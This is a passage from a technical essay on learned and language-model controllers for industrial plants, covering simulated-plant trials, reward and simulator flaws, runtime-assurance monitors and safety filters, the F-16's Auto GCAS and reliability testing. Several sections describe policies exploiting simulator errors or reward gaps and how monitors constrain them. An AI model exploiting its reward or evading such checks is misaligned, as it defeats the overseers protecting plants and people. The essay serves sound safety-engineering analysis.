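The companies' accounts omit one weakness of this arrangement. If the policy works badly, operators can stop it and return to conventional control, which for these two valves meant adjusting them by hand. Operators who did this nearly a hundred times a day in 2021 now get little practice, and anyone hired since may have had none.

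### Cooling systems and power grids

Google reported in 2018 that software from its sister company DeepMind was controlling the cooling in several Google data centres and saving about 30% of the cooling energy on average. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. The software then picked the combination predicted to use the least energy within safety limits. This method is closer to predictive control with a learned model than to the policy at Yokkaichi.

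The data centre's own control system checked each command, and operators could take back control at any time. An earlier version only recommended settings, and operators found that carrying them out took too much effort. Savings have been smaller elsewhere. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) reports savings of about 9% and 13% at two commercial sites.

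A more recent trial in London used software to manage a data centre's computing load rather than its cooling. According to T&D World's *UK Trial Demonstrates Data Centers Can Adjust Electricity Demand Using AI Technology* (2026), the software cut the power use of 96 AI chips by up to 40%, and in one test by about 30% within 30 seconds. The trial used real chips and more than 200 simulated grid events.

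Most published work on language models for power grids uses them to run studies. The program *AgentiGrid* sets up and interprets grid simulations. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) describes a system for grid operators' study tools that requires a person to check the work at certain points. Mistakes in a study can still mislead control-room operators, but people have time to find them.

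The US Department of Energy is funding tools that would support grid operators in real time (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*). Utilities are still working out how to judge such tools. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* reports that more than 25 organisations have joined an effort to develop a common way to decide whether an AI system is ready for operational use.

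Language models in control rooms are mostly either advisory or still only proposed. *NuHF Claw* (2026) proposes a system for nuclear plants in which the language model does not make decisions directly, because its output varies from one run to the next.

### Language models in charge of simulated plants

Researchers have been able to leave out the operator in simulated plants. Alhazmi (2026), in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, connected several language models to the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that control researchers have used for decades. Ordinary controllers ran the plant, and other software consulted the language model at regular intervals and when a new alarm sounded.

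The model received a summary of trends and margins, such as how long the pressure would take to reach its limit. It returned one diagnosis and one action, which could be to change a target, switch on a control scheme that engineers had prepared, run a prepared procedure, do nothing or shut the plant down. It could not move a valve directly, and a separate program checked its proposals.

Alhazmi ran each of 13 scenarios three times with different measurement noise. Five scenarios needed no intervention, five would trip the plant under basic control, and three required a change of product grade that basic control could not achieve. The last column of the table follows from Alhazmi's description of where the trips occurred.

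| What supervised the plant | Runs without a trip, out of 39 | Scenarios without a trip in any run, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing above basic control | 24 | 8 |
| Advanced control designed for this plant | 39 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high reasoning effort | 39 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low reasoning effort | 38 | 12 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | 11 |

This is an impressive result for models that had no training on the plant, but a fixed table of rules with the same information and available actions also prevented the trips that basic control allowed. The language model's advantage was in diagnosis, which matters to whoever has to repair the plant. Sonnet-5 at high effort named the right cause in all 15 runs that would otherwise have tripped, while the rules did so in two. However, a run counted as correct if any of the model's diagnoses in it was right.

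The test also contained only problems that the prepared schemes could fix, and Alhazmi did not compare the models with human operators. Testing the models on a new kind of fault would show much better whether they can replace an operator's judgement.

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tested smaller language models on a simulated plant where pumps fail, drums leak and cooling is lost, sometimes at the same time. The plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios when nobody intervened, and in nine when GPT-5 nano acted repeatedly with no check on whether its actions were sensible. In four scenarios with lost condenser cooling, no single action the paper evaluated could have kept the plant running.

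Their simulated clock stopped while the models were computing, which makes the results look better than they would on a real plant. The plant shuts down about seven minutes after the main reflux pump fails. Alhazmi instead let the plant run for another three minutes before each action took effect.

### Why a plant needs consistent answers

A single success rate doesn't show whether a program always fails on the same inputs or occasionally fails on any of them, and the difference matters a great deal in control. Suppose program A always answers 97 of 100 kinds of question correctly and always gets the other three wrong, while program B has a 97% chance of answering each kind correctly. Both score 97% on a single try. If someone asks each kind of question four times, A gets 97 kinds right every time, but B gets only about 89.

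If operators consult either program every 15 minutes, it makes about 35,000 decisions a year and could get about a thousand of them wrong. Engineers can find A's three bad cases by testing and avoid using it in them. But B can fail in a situation it has handled correctly a hundred times, so an operator who has watched it succeed repeatedly has little reason to expect its next mistake.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this difference with 544 questions that most people can answer, in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 language models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a group counted as correct only if the model succeeded consistently across repeats and variants, the same five averaged 86%, ranging from about 81% to 92%.

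The second figure matters in a plant because nearly the same situation recurs with slightly different readings. Operators learn from experience where advice is reliable, and that works only if similar situations produce similar advice. The 86% itself doesn't apply to control rooms, though, because Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and 73% of the errors involved visual perception. A language model that receives a plant's measurements as numbers would avoid many of those errors.

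Tests on control tasks are more encouraging but much smaller. Alhazmi's four configurations avoided a trip in 153 of 156 runs, or 98%. If a scenario counts as a success only when all three of its runs avoided a trip, the result is 49 of 52, or 94%. For GLM-5.2 alone, the two rates are 95% and 85%. In *AgentiGrid* (2026), four language models issued the right commands and reached the right verdict in all 120 sessions, but the task was a fairly simple grid study. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination of model, check and scenario only once, so their results can't measure consistency.

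### Conditions outside the training data

On 11 December 2023, two Waymo driverless taxis in Phoenix, Arizona, hit the same pickup truck a few minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards, at an angle across two lanes. Waymo said that its software had predicted the pickup's motion wrongly because the pickup wasn't moving in the direction it faced. The training data probably contained few similar examples. Every car with the same software has the same gaps, so a second taxi could repeat the mistake where a second human driver might well have kept clear.

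Conventional controllers fail outside their operating envelope too. A gain schedule is no use at speeds its table doesn't cover, and a level controller tuned for a half-full tank may do badly on an empty one. But an engineer can see where the table ends, whereas a neural network produces an output for any input, and nothing in that output shows that the situation is new. Adishchev and colleagues used their 1,024 tests to map where their policy works, and found that the plasma's current and width predicted success best. Such a map is useful, but it covers only the conditions that researchers chose to vary.

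### Simulator error

Alhazmi's language models could test an action in a simulator before proposing it, and the checking program used the same simulator. That simulator did not include the disturbance affecting the plant. In the trips that developed over many hours, it had predicted that actions which later contributed to the trip were safe. As with the shared gauge on the petrol tank, one error in a shared simulator can mislead both the controller and the check.

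Every control method that uses a model has this problem, as Doyle's optimal controller and the X-15 simulator showed. Trial-and-error learning can make it worse, because training rewards any behaviour that scores well in the simulator, including behaviour that exploits the simulator's errors.

If the tank's simulator closes the inlet valve instantly, a policy could learn to fill the tank at 400 cubic metres an hour to within a centimetre of the trip level and then shut the valve. A real valve that takes six minutes to close at a steady rate would let in another 20 cubic metres, raising the level 2 centimetres and tripping the plant on every such delivery. Degrave and colleagues reduced this risk by designing rewards and stopping rules that kept the policy away from conditions their simulator represented poorly.

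### A reward that leaves something out

The EAST policy had to pull the plasma off the wall, but it could earn a good reward by holding a stable plasma against it. Adishchev and colleagues therefore added a large bonus for getting the plasma off the wall. The policy then did so, but on the way it stretched the plasma much faster than the targets called for, as did nearly every version they trained. They suggest that the unusual shape makes the transition smoother. That may be right, but the bonus also outweighed the reward lost by missing the target shape for a while.

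A reward also determines how much extra performance outweighs an accident, whether or not the engineer intends it to. If running the tank nearly full earns two extra points per delivery and causes an overflow once in 1,000 deliveries, it increases the total reward unless the penalty for an overflow is more than 2,000 points. With the penalty of 1,000 suggested earlier, training would favor running the tank nearly full despite the overflows.

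Predictive and optimal controllers share this weakness because they also minimise an objective function that somebody wrote. A PID controller has no such function, but whoever tunes it can still aim for the wrong thing, such as keeping a level perfectly steady even though this wears out the valve.

Language models can fail in a similar way when their input omits useful information. In one of Alhazmi's scenarios, the summary included the target and measured product grades but not the difference between them. Sonnet-5 took no action in any of the three runs, and the grade ended 13.6 percentage points from its target. When the summary included the difference, the error fell to 0.2 percentage points.

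### Confident wrong outputs

The three trips in Alhazmi's experiment all involved a wrong diagnosis. Sonnet-5 at low effort diagnosed a sticking valve when the problem was the composition of the feed. GLM-5.2 diagnosed a compound fault during a disturbance that would have corrected itself, and its interventions drained a vessel until the plant tripped. In another run, GLM-5.2 began with the right diagnosis and then changed to a wrong one. Each command was individually acceptable to the checking program.

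The language models intervened in 42 of the 60 runs that required no intervention. Only one of those 42 runs ended in a trip, but on a real plant the other 41 would still have given operators something to investigate.

Vyas and Mercangöz had a second language model judge each proposed action, and plant stops rose from nine to 11 with GPT-5 nano and from 13 to 15 with Llama 3.2 3B. Increases of two could easily be chance in a single set of runs, but they give no reason to rely on the judge.

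A conventional controller can be just as wrong as a language model. If the tank's gauge sticks, the controller opens the valve without indicating that the reading might be wrong. But the stuck gauge gives only one false number, which an operator can check against a second gauge. A language model also gives a plausible explanation, and the operator may have to diagnose the fault independently to find out that the explanation is wrong.

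### Changes after retraining

A new version of a learned controller can be better on average but worse in a particular case. A documented example comes from a chatbot. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether various numbers were prime, and accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. Critics reasonably replied that the model's behavior had changed but it had not lost any ability. A plant that depended on the old behavior would still have had the same trouble.

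Retraining can change every number in a neural network at once, and passing the old version's tests doesn't guarantee that the new version will behave the same way between the tested cases. Retuning a conventional controller can also cause problems, but a PID controller has only three main settings, so engineers can see exactly what changed and recalculate the stability margins.

Yokogawa reports that the version installed at Yokkaichi in April 2022 was more stable than the one before. ENEOS staff were working on another version and said they could return to the current one if it didn't work. Keeping the old version is sensible, but it helps only after somebody notices that the new one is worse. A plant that rents a language model over the internet may not be able to go back, because the supplier can change or withdraw the model. The contract would need to fix the version and give the plant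 time to test a replacement.

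## Checking a controller while it runs

Engineers can limit what a learned controller's commands do to the plant even when they can't predict everything the controller will do. In runtime assurance, a separate program checks each command and overrides any unsafe one with a fallback. The engineers then only have to prove that the check and the fallback work, and they can retrain the controller without repeating that proof. The approach has saved at least a dozen fighter pilots, but it depends on working sensors and a good model of the plant.

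### Two controllers and a switch

The classic design is Simplex, which was developed in the 1990s for process control, according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017). An advanced controller, perhaps a neural network, normally runs the plant, while a simple baseline controller that engineers have proved safe stands by. A monitor watches the plant and the advanced controller's commands, and switches to the baseline controller when a command could make the plant unsafe. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor can also switch back to the advanced controller once the plant is safe and stable.

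The hard part is deciding when to switch to the baseline controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't brake in time. The monitor therefore has to act while the plant is still in a recoverable state. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines this as a state from which the baseline controller can keep the plant within its limits from then on. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 56 metres to stop from 30 metres per second, so at that speed it is recoverable 60 metres from the wall but not 50.

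Suppose the fuel terminal also has a smaller tank, with a surface area of 100 square metres and a level limit of 10 metres. Its inlet valve admits up to 6 cubic metres a minute and takes five minutes to close at a steady rate. The baseline controller closes the valve. As the valve closes, up to 15 cubic metres more flow in, which raises the level 15 centimetres if nothing flows out. If the monitor checks once a minute, the level can also rise 6 centimetres between checks. The monitor must therefore switch to the baseline controller at 9.79 metres or lower, and lower still if the gauge can be wrong by a few centimetres.

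If the monitor returned control as soon as the level fell below 9.79 metres, an advanced controller trained to keep the tank full would reopen the valve, and the two controllers would keep alternating. This switching, called chatter, wears out valves. Engineers usually prevent it by leaving the baseline controller in charge until the plant meets a stricter condition, such as a level of 9.5 metres, or until an operator hands control back.

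### Finding the recoverable states

One number is enough to describe the tank's recoverable states. For a plant with many interacting measurements, engineers can try to calculate these states beforehand, but the work grows very quickly with each added measurement. If they divide each measurement into 100 steps, two measurements give 10,000 combinations and six give a trillion. Cleverer methods avoid checking every combination, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that these also scale badly and can leave out many safe states. The monitor then intervenes when it doesn't need to.

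The alternative is to simulate the fallback during operation. Before accepting a command, the monitor calculates where the command would take the plant and what would happen if the baseline controller took over from there. If the simulated plant stays within its limits and ends in a known safe state, such as a car at rest, the monitor accepts the command. If not, the baseline controller takes over immediately, which is safe because the previous check already simulated that takeover. This is feasible for complicated plants, but small errors in the model and measurements affect the simulation more the further ahead it runs.

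*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) drops the requirement to prove the baseline controller safe in advance. If that controller can't find a new safe manoeuvre, the system carries out the last one that passed the check. In one case study, neural networks sometimes issued unsafe commands while flying groups of F-16s, but there were no collisions.

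Looking that far ahead matters because a series of commands that are each harmless on their own can ruin a plant, as happened with one of Alhazmi's language models. If its model of the plant is right, a monitor that requires every command to leave a way back to a safe state should reject the command that would remove the last one.

### The aviation standard

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) turns this design into requirements, mainly for uncrewed aircraft. It lets a developer use software that has not gone through the normal aerospace process, such as a neural network or a component from the car industry. The developer surrounds this "complex function" with four trusted parts. An input manager checks incoming data, a safety monitor watches for problems, a switch selects which function is in control, and one or more recovery functions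 keep the aircraft safe.

The developer has to work out the system's coverage, meaning the conditions in which the monitor can detect trouble and a recovery function can deal with it. Suppose a drone's monitor can detect a collision course at any speed, but its recovery climb works only above 20 metres a second. Below that speed the drone has no coverage, and ASTM does not allow the developer to rely on the system there. The developer must also allow for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery.

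ASTM advises against using a monitor to make up for a poorly designed complex function. This is good advice even if the recovery function is excellent, because the more often an aircraft needs recovery, the more often recovery will fail. If it fails once in 1,000 activations, an aircraft that needs it once a year will have a failure about once in 1,000 years, while an aircraft that needs it every day will have one about every three years. The standard lets developers change the complex function with little recertification, but a new version that triggers the monitor more often makes the aircraft less safe, since recovery has more chances to fail.

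Under the ASTM standard, a person can be either the "unassured function" or the recovery function. In the standard's example of a ground-collision system, the pilot is the unassured function, because a licensed pilot can still become disoriented or unconscious. A person is harder to justify as the recovery function, because the standard requires that function's output to be available at the moment the monitor selects it. A remote supervisor who needs a minute to work out what is happening can't meet that requirement.

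### Filters that trim a command

A safety filter changes an unsafe command as little as possible, which is less drastic than switching controllers when the command is only slightly too large. Many filters use a control barrier function, a formula for how much safety margin the plant has left. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), an overview of the theory, covers applications to cars and walking robots.

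For the small tank, the margin h is the distance in metres between the level and the limit:

h = H − L

Here H is the limit and L is the current level. The filter lets the margin shrink, but more and more slowly as it runs out:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The term dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes, and α is a constant the engineer chooses. If α is 0.05 per minute, the margin can shrink by at most 5% of its current value per minute. The limit is 2 centimetres a minute when 40 centimetres remain, and half a centimetre a minute when 10 remain.

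The level rises at a rate of (q_in − q_out)/A, where q_in is the inflow and q_out the measured outflow, both in cubic metres a minute, and A is the surface area in square metres. Combining this with the rule above gives the largest inflow the filter permits:

q_max = q_out + A × α × (H − L)

Suppose the measured outflow is 2 cubic metres a minute and the level is 9.6 metres. The permitted inflow is then 2 + 100 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 4 cubic metres a minute. If the learned controller requests 6, the filter reduces the request to 4, but it passes a request for 3 unchanged.

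| Level in metres | Largest permitted inflow | What a request for 6 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | 7 | 6 |
| 9.2 | 6 | 6 |
| 9.6 | 4 | 4 |
| 9.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10.0 | 2 | 2 |

At the limit, inflow equals outflow and the level stops rising. The learned controller has full control below 9.2 metres and gradually loses it above that, whereas the Simplex monitor does not intervene until 9.79 metres, when it shuts the valve.

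With several valves and limits, the filter solves a small optimisation problem in each cycle. It chooses the valve settings u that minimise ‖u − u_des‖², the sum of the squared differences from the requested settings u_des, while satisfying a rule like the tank's for every limit. If the plant has momentum, the margin h has to take speed into account. For a car approaching a wall, h could be d − v²/(2b), where d is the distance to the wall, v is the speed and b is the maximum braking deceleration.

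### When the measurement is wrong

The tank's filter relies on the outflow meter. If the meter sticks at 2 cubic metres a minute when nothing is flowing out, and the controller always requests more than the filter permits, the filter still admits 2 cubic metres a minute at the 10-metre limit. The level keeps rising until it settles at 10.4 metres, where the permitted inflow reaches zero. A tank that starts at 9.6 metres passes the limit after about 14 minutes, even though the filter is working as designed.

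The overshoot is the error in the outflow divided by A × α, here 2/5 or 0.4 metres. A larger α reduces the overshoot, but the filter then starts to act later and has to close the valve faster. If α were 0.5, the filter would first cut a request for 6 at 9.92 metres and would then have to reduce the inflow by 2 cubic metres a minute every minute, but the tank's valve can reduce it by only 1.2. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) analyses how such model errors affect barrier functions in general.

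A cautious engineer could ignore the meter and assume that nothing flows out. The permitted inflow would then be 5 × (10 − L), and the level could not pass 10 metres whatever the outflow was. But when tankers are drawing 2 cubic metres a minute, the tank would fill only to 9.6 metres. Protecting against a bad meter in this way would leave 40 cubic metres of storage unused, which seems a small loss when the tank holds petrol.

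The filter still depends on the level gauge. If the gauge freezes at 9.6 metres, the filter goes on allowing an inflow of 4 cubic metres a minute. With an outflow of 2, the level reaches the limit 20 minutes later and keeps rising until the tank overflows. So a filter doesn't replace the independent trip, which has its own level switch.

### Safe but stuck, and other side effects

A filter can also keep a machine safe but prevent it from doing its job. For example, a robot whose goal lies directly behind a pillar may stop permanently in front of the pillar, because no small step the filter permits brings it closer to the goal. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses such unwanted resting points, along with filters that make a system cycle endlessly or drift away without limit.

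Sometimes no command satisfies every rule. Suppose the tank's level limit requires an inflow below 2 cubic metres a minute, but the pipeline needs at least 3 to keep its pressure down. The filter's optimisation problem then has no solution, so the designer must decide beforehand which limit to relax. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives tests that can rule out such conflicts in advance. The tests apply only to linear plants, though many industrial controllers already use linear models.

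Researchers disagree about whether filters cause chatter. Hobbs and colleagues recommend filters partly because their output varies smoothly, while *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chatter as a drawback of filters and recommends Simplex over them for computers with little processing power. Both can be right, because a smooth formula still passes on noise from the measurements. In the tank example, a 1-centimetre flicker in the gauge reading changes the permitted inflow by 0.05 cubic metres a minute when α is 0.05, and by 0.5 when α is 0.5.

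Process plants may need a safety filter that is easier to adjust. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter built from a set of states that engineers already know to be safe, with one parameter that controls how early it intervenes. The filter is guaranteed to keep the plant within its limits as long as disturbances stay within a stated size. The guarantee does not cover the paper's faster version, which uses a learned approximation.

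### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The best record of runtime assurance in service comes from US Air Force F-16s, where the untrusted controller is the pilot. Pilots can pass out in tight turns, lose track of which way is up or concentrate on a target for too long. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

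The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, continually predicts what would happen if it took over now. Its only manoeuvre is to roll the wings level and pull up at 5 g. The system calculates the path this would take from the aircraft's position, speed and performance, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain plus a safety buffer. If the path is about to touch the buffer, the system flies the manoeuvre, then hands back control once the aircraft will clear the ground. Engineers can test a single manoeuvre thoroughly and pilots recognise it from their training, although a more sophisticated system could calculate the best escape for each situation.

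The designers' first requirement was to do no harm, their second was not to interfere, and only their third was to prevent collisions. The system must not activate during landing or refuelling, if the aircraft is too slow to pull up, or if a component the system relies on has failed. Pilots can interrupt the manoeuvre, start it themselves or switch the system off. For low-level flying, they can also select a smaller buffer, which gives less protection.

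This order makes sense because a system cannot prevent crashes if pilots switch it off. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot thought a single false activation would probably lead pilots to do so. To find out when an activation would be a nuisance, pilots in a 1995 study flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from the results that an activation would not be a nuisance if less than 1.5 seconds remained before it was too late to avoid the ground. At 400 knots, an aircraft covers about 300 metres in that time.

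Air Combat Command reports that testing ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. The Air Force began fitting the system in September 2014. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The instructor radioed three times for the student to recover. At about the third call, the system levelled the wings and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At its earlier rate of descent, it would have fallen 3,000 feet in little more than three seconds.

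Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, probably because that count is older. The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) reports that the Air Force Safety Center also counts all three F-22 activations between 2016 and 2021 as saves, while Lockheed Martin is sure of only one. Using Lockheed Martin's F-16 count, the total for both types of aircraft is 13 to 15 saves.

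Counting saves means judging what would otherwise have happened, and some pilots might have recovered without help. That is very unlikely for those who were unconscious, such as the student in Arizona and the two pilots over Nevada in 2020 described by Popular Science. The totals also leave out false activations and any crashes the system failed to prevent, so they don't give a success rate. The Research Laboratory's claim that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes is an estimate of its potential, not a result from service.

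Auto GCAS has also been unavailable when an aircraft was in trouble. On 6 May 2023 an F-16C crashed near Osan Air Base in South Korea. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it had a partial electrical failure 11 seconds after take-off, and within 30 seconds it lost its navigation system, Auto GCAS and other essential equipment. The failure left the pilot without reliable instruments, and also without automatic protection, because Auto GCAS can't work without navigation data.

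### Filters around learned controllers

Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, tested a filter on two robots that had learned to move by trial and error, a Kinova arm and a Unitree H1 humanoid. The filter sits between the learned policy and the motors, and it works with any policy without retraining. On the real humanoid, a policy already trained with safety in mind broke its limits 10.04 times a second without the filter and 0.80 times a second with it, a 92% reduction.

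A rate of 0.80 violations a second is a big improvement, but it is still 48 a minute, which is far from a guarantee. A violation doesn't necessarily mean a fall. In theory, a barrier function keeps a machine within its limits at all times. But a real humanoid's motors, joints and feet differ from the model, so engineers should measure how often the actual machine breaks the filter's limits before they rely on the proof.

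*CBF-RL* (2025) instead uses the filter during training, because a policy that never experienced a filter's corrections in training can behave too cautiously when engineers add one later. The policy trained in simulation while a filter corrected its commands, and part of its reward favoured actions that needed little correction. Using this policy, a Unitree G1 humanoid then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter.

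Training with a filter is a good idea, but removing the filter afterwards gives up the main benefit of runtime assurance, which is protection in situations that training didn't cover. Keeping it would be safer, and a well-trained policy would rarely trigger it. The reward for needing little correction also matters, because without it a policy for the petrol tank could learn to request the maximum inflow all the time and rely on the filter to control the level. This would work well in the simulator, but on the real tank the level would reach 10.4 metres the first time the outflow meter stuck.

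### Plants with no safe stop

Runtime assurance is easiest when the plant has a safe state it can stay in. A car can stop, and the tank's inlet valve can close. An aeroplane has to keep flying, so its fallback might be to circle in clear air, and a spacecraft's might be an orbit that stays clear of other objects. These fallbacks are safe only for a while. The aeroplane, for example, will run out of fuel. A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, a problem the staff at Fukushima Daini faced, so its fallback needs pumps and power for days.

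Two fallbacks can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted area. One design deals with the most dangerous problem first, so the aircraft pulls up and may cross the boundary. Another can look for a manoeuvre that solves both problems, but it is far more expensive to build and test. Crossing the boundary is usually less harmful than hitting the ground, which favours the simpler design unless the aircraft could collide with an airliner on the other side.

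*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that Simplex also loses its guarantee if an operating system fault crashes the monitor or the baseline controller. If both share a computer with the neural network being checked, one crash can stop all three. A small separate computer for the monitor costs little compared with most of the plants that would need it.

Bad data can make the protection a hazard. If an F-16's navigation unit reported that the aircraft was upside down when it wasn't, Auto GCAS could roll it over and pull it into the ground. The system therefore tests its own inputs and doesn't activate if one has failed. ASTM similarly requires the input manager to check whether measurements are consistent with each other, as the leak check on the petrol tank does. But such a check only reveals that something is wrong, and the designer still has to choose between acting on doubtful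 data and not acting. For the tank, the obvious choice is to close the inlet valve, but for an aircraft near the ground there may be no good choice.

### Who has the last word

When the operator and the monitor disagree, the first comparison is between the time left before the plant can't recover and the time a person needs to respond. A manoeuvre that starts 1.5 seconds before it is too late can't wait for a pilot's approval, and the pilot may be unconscious.

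At the terminal, whether an operator can respond in time depends on the flow. If the small tank is at 9.6 metres and has a net inflow of 2 cubic metres a minute, it reaches its limit in 20 minutes, which is long enough for an operator who needs 15 minutes to notice, understand and act. At 6 cubic metres a minute, it reaches the limit in less than seven minutes, and the same operator will be too late. Designers should plan for the fastest inflow the equipment allows, because the operator can't control which case occurs. The worst arrangement is for the system to wait for a person who has no time to respond, as Uber's test car did in Tempe when it delayed hard braking.

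Whether a person should be able to overrule the monitor depends on how much harm a mistaken intervention would do. Closing the tank's inlet valve unnecessarily delays a delivery, and no operator ever needs to fill the tank past its limit, so the console shouldn't have a button that allows it. The operator should always be able to close the valve, though, even when the monitor detects no problem. In plants that can stop safely, it makes sense to let either the person or the monitor stop the process, and to require clearance from both before it restarts.

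A mistaken intervention by an aircraft's automation can kill people, as happened with MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX. Auto GCAS has far more authority than MCAS needed, but it checks its inputs, alerts the pilot when it starts and stops, and lets the pilot override it. The alerts matter because pilots can make little use of an override if they don't know the system is acting. Pilots also train with Auto GCAS, whereas MAX pilots had not trained with MCAS.

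An off switch also creates a risk, because someone who turns off the protection for a good reason may forget to turn it back on. Hobbs and colleagues report that the switch helped pilots trust Auto GCAS, so removing it could have reduced overall protection. A compromise for slower plants is to let the override expire. If a terminal operator disables the filter to test the inlet valve, the filter could come back on after half an hour, and the independent trip should stay on throughout.

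## Evidence gathered before a system enters service

A monitor can limit what a learned controller does, but engineers still need evidence that the monitor, the fallback and the operators will work. Testing can support modest claims, such as a failure rate of one in 10,000 hours. No practical test is long enough to measure the rate of the rarest failures, so engineers also rely on earlier experience, mathematical proof and gradual introduction into service.

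### What failure-free hours show

Suppose a controller fails at a constant average rate of r times an hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−rT), which falls to 5% when r × T is about 3. After 3/r hours without a failure, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below r, because a controller with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of running that long without failing.

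| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one controller |
|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years |
| One in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years |
| One in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| One in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

If the controller fails once during the test, the requirement rises from 3/r to about 4.7/r.

The learned policy at the Yokkaichi chemical plant had run for more than four years, or about 35,000 hours, without causing a problem. That supports a claim of about one failure in 12,000 hours, if the plant and the policy stayed much the same throughout. The policy would have to run for another 30 years without a problem to support a claim of one in 100,000, the lowest failure rate that the British regulator HSE accepts for an ordinary controller.

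Safeguards that act only when needed are easier to test. To claim with 95% confidence that the trip on the petrol tank fails less than once in 100 demands, a technician has to see it work about 300 times in a row. At ten minutes a test, that takes 50 hours. But the tests have to resemble real demands, and 300 tests of a clean new switch are weak evidence about one that has spent a year in petrol vapour.

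The records also have to show whether a faulty trip closed the valve needlessly or failed to close it. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study the same problem in a car's safety monitor, which can intervene needlessly or fail to intervene. They found that records which only count failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the analyst tries to use them cautiously.

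### One failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours is more reasonable than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a system that just meets this limit still has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

Testing many copies at once shortens the time needed, but not enough to be practical. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies running continuously, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to occur. Testers rarely have more than ten copies of a fault-tolerant flight computer because they are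 so expensive.

Another hope was to fix each fault as it appeared and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six experimental programs. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on fewer than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to meet the aviation requirement, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. The estimates for the other programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

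Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so those that remain rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so engineers can't simply carry over their confidence in the old version to the new one.

Simulation can run faster than real time, which helps most with slow plants. Butler and Finelli calculated that about 32 years of testing could show that a program receiving one input an hour meets the aviation requirement, if each test took a tenth of a second. A flight controller receives at least ten inputs a second, so tests at that speed would run no faster than real time. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that cheaper computers have made very long simulated tests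 feasible. However, the simulator may be unrealistic, and the software that checks the test results may be wrong.

Littlewood and Strigini deny that the 1993 argument set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, although people often cite it that way. Their reason is that the kinds of evidence available for a few lines of code in a reactor's protection system are very different from those available for a national air traffic system.

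### Earlier evidence and simple designs

The 3/r rule treats the test as the only evidence, although engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, worked out how much this prior knowledge can help with self-driving cars. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the 3/r rule requires 275 million miles without a death to show that a self-driving car is at least as safe as human drivers.

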